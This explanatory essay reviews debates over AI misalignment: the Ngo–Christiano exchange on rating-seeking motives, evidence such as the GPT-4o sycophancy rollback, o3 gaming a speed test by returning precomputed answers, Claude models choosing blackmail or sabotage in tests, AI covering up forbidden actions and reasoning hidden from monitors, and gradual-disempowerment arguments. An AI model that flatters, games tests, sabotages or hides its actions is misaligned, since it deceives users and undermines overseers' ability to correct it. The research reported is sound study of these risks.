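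Another participant in the discussion asked why people couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems later. Christiano said they might fail, because the problem could be very hard and there might be little time. He thought serious investment might not begin until five to ten years before AI made growth explosive. After that, people might no longer be able to perceive or affect what was happening.

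### Following instructions or pleasing the instructor

After clearing up the misunderstanding, Ngo and Christiano discussed generalisation, meaning how behaviour or motives learned in training carry over to new tasks and longer periods. Developers can't train a system on thousands of tasks that each last ten years, so Ngo expected them to train it on short tasks and rely on it to apply what it had learned to longer ones.

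He thought that a goal like "reduce reported crime" would carry over badly from short timescales to long ones, because reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years. He expected a general motive to follow instructions to carry over better, because a system could learn it from many kinds of task, and such a motive isn't strongly biased towards easily measured goals.

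Christiano pointed out that the same training could instead produce a motive to do whatever the instructor would rate highly. The two motives lead to identical behaviour on most training tasks. They differ when the system can fool its instructor, and in those cases a system that seeks high ratings scores better.

Ngo replied by distinguishing training feedback from deployment feedback, which developers use to decide whether to release a system or keep it running. Training feedback has to be inexpensive because developers need huge amounts of it, but they can spend far more per system on deployment feedback. Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines studying the effects of the most powerful AIs for years. A system that had learned to please its trainers would have had no practice at fooling those researchers. One commenter on the post guessed that deployment feedback could be 1,000 to 10,000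 times as expensive as training feedback, and suggested that the dispute depended on whether deployment feedback is closer to training feedback or to what people really want.

Christiano thought it was closer to training feedback. He expected developers to design their training to do well on deployment checks, and he thought collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans was quite realistic. He also argued that if a system's motives survive the move from one-second tasks to one-month tasks, the move from one month to two years shouldn't be much of an obstacle. The first multiplies the length of a task by about 2.6 million, or roughly six orders of magnitude, while the second multiplies it by only 24, or about one order of magnitude.

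Christiano then gave a simplified case in which people train a system on human evaluations after one week, check it with evaluations after one year, and really care about evaluations after a hundred years. He saw a significant chance that the system would pass the one-year check but not keep working indefinitely. On the scale of multiples he used, the jump from a year to a century (100 times) is only slightly bigger than the jump from a week to a year (52 times). But developers can keep choosing systems until one passes the one-year check, which they can't do with the hundred-year evaluations. He also considered this case much better than the real one, in which nobody can properly define what people want.

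Ngo doubted that selection over years would matter much, because it is slow and engineers mostly rely on deliberate design and on experiments lasting days or weeks. He also argued that a system receives its instructions directly but may never observe its reward. Early in training it would be bad at fooling people, so it might learn to follow instructions before flattery or deceit worked. Christiano replied that models were already responding to quirks in how people evaluated them.

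By the end, Ngo was much more sympathetic to Christiano's argument. He accepted that "do what the instructor would rate highly" was a plausible thing to learn and that many types of training could teach it, which made his objection about long tasks less important. He had no strong view on how likely it was. He still thought the gap between training and deployment feedback would protect people somewhat, and that Christiano was relying on an unexplained idea of which generalisations are "natural".

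Christiano thought the generalisation in Part I was more likely than Ngo did, but he wasn't sure that their probabilities differed much. He put the chance of getting a good generalisation, if people really tried, at at least 25% or 50% and at most 50% or 75%. He also thought many details of his story were probably unrealistic.

### What recent models have learned

We should expect systems that have learned to earn high ratings to flatter their users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its tests before release had mostly looked good, although some testers felt that something was slightly off. Easily collected feedback had pushed the model the wrong way and the early checks had missed it, as Christiano would have predicted.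 But wider use exposed the problem and OpenAI reversed the update, which is an example of Ngo's second default. This was an easy case because users could see the flattery.

Models also game their tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated when asked to make a program faster. It found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this, it answered no every time. In the 2021 exchange, Ngo had pointed out how quickly people learn sophisticated concepts from verbal instructions, and Christiano had replied that the issue was motives, not concepts. The o3 case fits Christiano's reply, because the model cheated even though it could recognise that the user didn't want this.

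Some experiments on alignment training support Ngo's optimism. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional situations where they could achieve a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of refusing similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

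The researchers then tried examples in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. These worked as well as the larger set, which had about 28 times as much data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. A motive the model learned by giving advice had carried over to situations in which it acted for itself, which is the kind of generalisation Ngo hoped for.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on close imitations of the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Anyone who relied on the test alone would have thought the problem was solved. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training encouraged that.

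*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) directly supports Christiano's claim that the same feedback can teach different motives. The researchers trained models on documents discussing how the models should behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. This result also helps Ngo's case, because developers can use such documents to influence which motive a model learns.

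It is less clear how widely such methods work. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour on other alignment tests. They succeeded with one open model but got much weaker results with others, possibly because their training data wasn't good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

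In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including flattery and deception. The best methods also worked on larger models and on tests the agents hadn't optimised for, and they beat methods from 28 experienced human researchers. This is good news about flattery. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that public benchmarks already measure, so their success is also an example of Christiano's original point that optimisation works best where success is easy to measure.

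These experiments were all far shorter than the periods of years that Ngo and Christiano were arguing about. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less positive about the training itself. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. AI systems, including Claude, have also tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who check its written reasoning may miss more. Ngo was counting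 on careful checks after training to catch what training got wrong, and those checks will have to rely more on looking inside the models.

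## Gradual disempowerment: what happens when institutions no longer need people

Ngo and Christiano disagreed mainly about what AI systems would learn to pursue. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues argued that people could lose control of society even if every AI system did its own job as instructed. They describe people gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them. They also published the argument as a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

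### The six claims

The authors apply the word "aligned" to institutions as well as to AI systems. An institution is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six claims:

1. Governments, markets and other large systems shape the future, and today they are fairly well aligned. Nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
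3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can worsen misalignment in the others.
6. If enough of them drift, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

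The argument depends mostly on the distinction in the second claim. Strikes, boycotts and elections are explicit steering, which everyone can see. Implicit steering happens without anyone intending it. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, whatever it thinks of them. A general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit steering because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

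### Economy, culture and state

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People therefore do most of the producing and most of the buying, and they can buy things mainly because they can do useful work. AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would end this. Ngo compares it to the way engines ended the economic value of horses. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't, and workers would stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace.

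Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture is more speculative. They treat ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread. Until now every idea has needed people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create, spread and consume culture would remove that limit. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a short prompt can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models can easily reproduce it.

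States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. The closest existing parallel to a state without that dependence is the "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position. It could also automate its police and army, as in the coup scenarios, and would then have less to fear from protests.

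This account of the state relies on citizens' bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. Ngo had played down bargaining power and credited most moral progress to the consciences of elites. If he was right about history, citizens who lost their economic value would keep more protection than Kulveit and colleagues expect.

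Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can worsen each other's failures as well as correct them. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which lets them replace more people. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people are better off economically, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them.

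The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence, which dependence on AI doesn't necessarily cause.

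### How far this answers Ngo

Ngo's two defaults are that useful technologies do more good than harm and that people stop plainly harmful uses. Kulveit and colleagues answer these better than Christiano's scenario did. They argue that technology has usually been good for people because growth has always needed them, and that this record may not continue if growth stops needing them. They also explain how people could see a harm and still fail to stop it, mainly because of competitive pressure, which is one of the reasons on Clarke's list.

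Kulveit and colleagues say that people and institutions following their own incentives can drive gradual disempowerment, even without deliberate or agentic action by AIs. Their account also doesn't depend on narrow systems that cheat on a large scale or on easily measured goals, the two things Ngo found hardest to believe in Christiano's story.

But the argument assumes AI that can replace people in most roles, so it is about general AI and does not support the idea that narrow tools could disempower humanity. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while people were still needed for much of the work, they would keep some of their implicit influence.

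Ngo's defaults also remain plausible partly because the paper gives little indication of how strong the pressures it describes are. Competition pushes towards replacing people, but self-interest, regulation and public anger push back, and showing that competitive pressure exists doesn't show that it will outweigh them.

### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson, who also worked on AI-enabled coups, makes this criticism among others in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He calls the original paper a useful way of looking at misalignment and power concentration, but doubts that it identifies an important separate risk.

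His economic objection is that people can lose their wages without losing their income. Humans own the capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between systems that anyone can copy may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50%. This would make some people far richer than others, but it wouldn't disempower everyone.

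If people keep the money, Davidson expects them to keep their cultural influence too, because they will decide what culture to pay for. He thinks some will fall for manipulative content, but they will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are doing well. He also doesn't see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were aligned. Truthful AI advisers would warn them, and the group would be small enough to reach a deal. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

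Davidson also rejects the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might serve their interests better than they would.

Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a gradual problem gives people years to study it and better AI to help them, whereas a coup may succeed before anyone can respond. He also doubts that AI would stay moderately misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems, thinking over a hundred times faster than people, could work on alignment while disempowerment unfolded. If they were aligned enough to help, alignment would keep improving, and if they sabotaged the work, the problem would be the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. He allows that they might neither help nor sabotage, but thinks people would probably notice.

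Davidson doesn't cite Ngo, but his argument closely resembles the dilemma about narrow and general systems that Ngo had put to Christiano. Davidson says that aligned AI leaves some humans in charge and that badly misaligned AI brings back the standard takeover story. Both argue that the new risk is not a separate category, but neither argument establishes how large the risk is.

Davidson then tried to build the strongest version of the paper's case. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms selling AI products. In this scenario, customers prefer systems that flatter them, so companies stop offering truthful ones. New ideologies justify letting AI pursue its own projects, and people who object invest less and lose ground. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that gives them a little of the value it creates and diverts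 over 99% elsewhere. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely.

### Does owning the capital keep people in control?

A toy calculation helps show what is at stake in the economic dispute. The numbers are invented, except for labour's starting share, and are not a forecast. Suppose AI makes an economy ten times larger while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%.

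| Toy economy | Total income | Wages | Capital income people control | Share of all income people control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100% |
| With AI, people control all capital income | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 100% |
| With AI, people control a fifth of capital income | 1,000 | 50 | 190 | 24% |

If people control all the capital income, as Davidson expects, humanity as a whole loses nothing when wages collapse. If they control only a fifth of it, they are 2.4 times richer than today but direct less than a quarter of the economy, which is relative disempowerment.

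Averages don't show the effect on most people, however. Suppose that a tenth of the population owns all the capital and that everyone earns the same wage. The other nine-tenths get 54 out of 100 today. In the AI economy they get 45 out of 1,000, so they are poorer in absolute terms too. Paying them the proceeds of a tax of about 52% on capital income would restore their 54% share, but about 92% of their income would then come from the state.

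Kulveit raised this kind of dependence in the discussion under Davidson's post, arguing that the state would matter more once people had no wages, because it enforces both property rights and taxes. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. A co-author answered that someone who loses their savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Davidson proposed giving everyone a sum from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. This would end the need for yearly redistribution, but people would still need a state that respects property.

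Kulveit also pointed out that owning a share of everything would be hard while technology was transforming the economy. His co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another participant replied that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so the rules favour rich humans over poor ones rather than AI over humans. This reply seems right, and it supports Davidson's prediction that power will become concentrated.

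"Gradual Disempowerment" also replies that formal ownership does not guarantee real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has little say over how the government spends them. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

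A commenter on Davidson's post objected that English kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and opponents later overthrew James II. On this reading, the history of monarchy is more like a violent AI takeover followed by other countries' surrender. The aristocrats are a better example of gradual disempowerment, because a class can lose its relative position without anyone confiscating its property. But the aristocrats lost their position to other people, so the example doesn't show wealth leaving human hands altogether.

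### The other replies

Kulveit thought Davidson assumed too much about what "alignment" means. He said that gradual disempowerment could happen even with AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Only a much more ambitious kind of alignment, such as having AI carry out what humanity would want after careful reflection, would rule it out. Davidson understood the distinction but still disagreed. He would worry much less about gradual disempowerment with AI aligned to the lower standard than about AI that seeks power.

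They also disagreed about whose wishes a government's AI would follow. Kulveit expected it to serve the institution, leaving officials to approve its decisions. If it served the president personally, he said, the country would be turning into a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice and change its goals, or why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people. Kulveit and colleagues have no detailed answer, which is probably the largest gap in their case that *everyone* would lose power.

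Kulveit argued that culture forms buyers' tastes, so they don't simply choose it according to fixed ones. He gave the example of anonymous Twitter accounts that influence right-wing debate in America but are run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no economic power. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems producing culture. Kulveit answered that humans already produce clickbait for money, and that companies owned by shareholders would compete to produce more of it.

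Another co-author gave three reasons why leaders might fail to act together even if they understood the danger:

- A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, which would put pressure on rivals to do the same.
- Cooperation produces gains, but the parties may never agree on how to divide them.
- Aligned systems may perform worse than misaligned ones, so competitors may refuse to use them even when they are available.

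The last point weakens Davidson's claim that disempowerment needs misalignment. Even if the claim is right, competition could keep misaligned systems in use after someone has found a solution. This is also a reason not to wait, since companies and governments could become dependent on those systems in the meantime.

One commenter suggested a more modest use for the paper. If the economy still needed people, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic, because whoever was in charge would have to keep them alive and working. A co-author agreed, noting that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. The most defensible version of the argument seems to be that a coup, a dictatorship or a misaligned AI is more dangerous when the economy doesn't need people, whether or not losing their economic role could disempower everyone by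 itself.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

There is almost no direct evidence about society-wide disempowerment, but researchers have looked for a related problem in individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

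They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. To protect privacy, they had one AI model filter out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rate the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating.

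The most common severe problem was the potential to distort users' beliefs, which was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users they were right to believe they were victims of organised persecution. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since users who regret something may never return to say so.

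At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the increase came from changes in the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings.

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average only where users showed signs of having acted on Claude's advice or judgement against their own values. This supports Christiano's worry about easily measured goals, because users gave quick approval to some of the conversations most likely to mislead them. But when Anthropic used a model trained to score responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on a set of test prompts, its scores neither favoured nor penalised such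 behaviour overall.

These results are much less informative about control of society. One connection Sharma and colleagues suggest is that people may compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams produce better work but express the AI's values, important work could drift away from human values. The study doesn't test this. It also finds the least trouble in software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. But the economic part of the disempowerment argument is about people losing their jobs to AI, and a programmer could lose their job without a chatbot distorting their beliefs.

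Kulveit and colleagues propose more relevant measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much democratic processes still affect outcomes. A fall in labour's share would be a warning sign, but we couldn't tell from it who controlled the rest, as the toy calculation shows.

### Ngo on efficiency and autonomy

In March 2026 Ngo published an essay that bears on this dispute, although it doesn't revisit his 2021 post. He criticises "econ-brained" people, who rely too heavily on economic reasoning. They notice gains in efficiency, which are easy to count, and overlook losses of autonomy. Autonomy here means roughly the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you.

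One of his examples is free trade, which made America richer but also moved so much manufacturing abroad that American military supply chains now depend on China. He argues that economists usually ask what is rational at the margin, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case.

Ngo applies the same criticism to forecasts about AGI and names Christiano among the influential people who often use economic abstractions. His list of econ-brained ideas includes paying AIs to cooperate, tracking progress towards AGI through GDP growth, and expecting AGI to arrive as separate tools or services rather than as unified agents. He mostly leaves readers to work out why each is wrong. He admits that econ-brained thinkers predicted the spread of AI and the huge investment in it. He suggests that economics may work better in the short term, while political forces matter more in the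 long term, especially once AIs can wield political power themselves.

Davidson's economic objection leaves out autonomy as Ngo defines it. The majority in the toy economy could live very well on their tax-funded income, but they would have little autonomy, because they couldn't support themselves if the state turned against them. The same test makes Ngo's 2021 view that society could survive much greater inequality look less secure.

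The table compares the three accounts.

| | Ngo (2021) | Christiano (2019) | Kulveit and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Systems assumed** | Mostly AI that is not a general agent seeking power, plus digital minds | Capable, general systems that people can't fully understand | AI able to replace people in most roles, which need not seek power |
| **Mechanism** | Several: rule by a small group, manipulation, war, misuse and exploitation of digital minds | Training produces systems that pursue high scores or influence | Institutions stop needing people and so stop serving them |
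| **Who ends up with power** | In the worst political case, a small group or one dictator | AI systems, with human values as one weak influence among many | No particular person: AI-run institutions follow their own incentives |
| **Why correction might fail** | No rival can overthrow the ruler, though Ngo expected people to correct many other harms | Indicators look good, society becomes too complex to understand, and AI systems resist change | Those who hold back lose to competitors, and fixing one institution puts more strain on another |
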